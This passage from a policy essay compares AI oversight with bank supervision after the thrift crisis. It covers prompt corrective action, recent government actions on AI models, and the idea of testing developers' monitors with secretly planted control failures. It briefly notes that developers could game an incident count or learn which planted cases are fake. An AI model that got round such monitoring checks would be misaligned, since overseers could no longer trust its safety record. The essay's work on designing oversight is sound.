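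The withdrawal most clearly contradicts the forbearance prediction. An administration that wanted to win the AI race took a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days. But this does not show that the government would expose a control failure. Officials who can restrict models case by case can also choose to leave one alone, and outsiders can't judge those decisions without seeing the reasons for them. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. In Boot and Thakor's model, this kind of secrecy lets a supervisor delay action without hurting his reputation.

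The administration has also asked for outside auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements a White House accord they signed in September. It is a step towards the duty to look that AI oversight has mostly lacked, but it is voluntary. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors should check against are settled.

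State officials have not looked away either. The Next Web reports that 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. But all these actions followed incidents that outsiders already knew about or concerned models that the companies had announced. None of them shows how a regulator would behave if it alone knew of a failure that would embarrass it, which was the position of the Ohio examiners in 1980.

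### Taking the choice away from the supervisor

After the thrift crisis, Congress decided to trust supervisors less. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced "prompt corrective action", under which a fall in a bank's capital obliges its supervisor to act. The original rules sorted banks into five groups, using capital as a share of total assets and as a share of assets weighted by risk:

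| Group | Capital, weighted by risk | Capital, unweighted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | Normal supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to raise capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The supervisor must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or new managers |
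| Critically undercapitalised | No separate limit | Tangible capital of 2% or less | The supervisor must generally take the bank over within 90 days |

The supervisor can postpone the last step, but must justify the delay and get the FDIC's agreement. In the 1980s, a supervisor instead had to justify closing a thrift and could leave it open without explanation. Making closure a legal requirement also weakens the reputational motive, because a required closure reflects less on the supervisor who carries it out.

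The rule has a mixed record. In its 2011 report *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the crisis that began in 2008. Most banks that fell below the limits did not recover, and every one that failed cost the fund money. Supervisors told the auditors that the rule still helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged banks to raise capital earlier. The rule's main weakness was its reliance on capital, which lags behind a bank's troubles. Supervisors had often noticed the problems well before capital fell, but had not acted consistently.

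Supervisors could still tamper with the measure, too. IndyMac, a large Californian thrift, failed in July 2008. The US Treasury's inspector general found that in May an official at the thrift regulator had let it record an $18 million payment from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top group, so it didn't need the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits.

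Even an honest supervisor would have missed the original thrift problem under this rule. The thrift in the first example had $100 of home loans and $5 of capital at book value, or 5% of its assets. Home loans usually count at half their value in the risk-weighted measure, so its risk-weighted capital ratio was 10%. It would have counted as well capitalised on the day interest rates rose to 12%, although the market value of its assets was $36.50 less than its debts. Silicon Valley Bank also counted as well capitalised until shortly before it failed, because its capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds. In 1989 Kane had asked for both published estimates of market value and a duty to intervene well before insolvency, but Congress adopted only a version of the duty to intervene.

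An AI version would need a limit that forced a regulator to restrict any model that crossed it, whether or not officials wanted to. Choosing what to measure is the hard part. When METR looked at Anthropic's July models, it could not say with confidence whether they had crossed the company's own warning threshold, even after seeing private evidence. If a law had required a shutdown at that threshold, the company and the regulator would have spent months arguing over what it meant. Mehta's proposed tiers are the closest existing design, but they depend on weights he calls illustrative.

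Counting incidents, though it looks simpler, could punish the company that finds more of its own failures. Suppose that two developers each have 100 control failures a month, and that a law suspends any model with more than 30 known failures. One developer searches its logs well and finds 60, so its model is suspended. The other finds only 20 and carries on. The first developer would then have good reason to search less. The problem is milder with bank capital. A bank that examines its loans honestly reports larger losses, but examiners can value the loans for themselves.

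A better measure would be one that improves when the developer looks harder for misbehaviour, such as the share of planted cases that its monitors catch. If an auditor secretly planted 200 serious cases in the logs each month and the monitors caught fewer than 180, the law could require the developer to cut its agents off from outside networks until the monitors passed a new test. The regulator would not have to judge anyone's intentions. The developer could still cheat if it learned which cases were fake, so someone independent would have to write them and change them often.

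This would measure a developer's safeguards, as the capital rule measures a bank's cushion against losses. It would reveal little about how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen, so a regulator could enforce it strictly and still leave a dangerous model in use. Until regulators have a trusted measure of that danger, an automatic rule can cover only the safeguards, and officials will have to decide the rest themselves.
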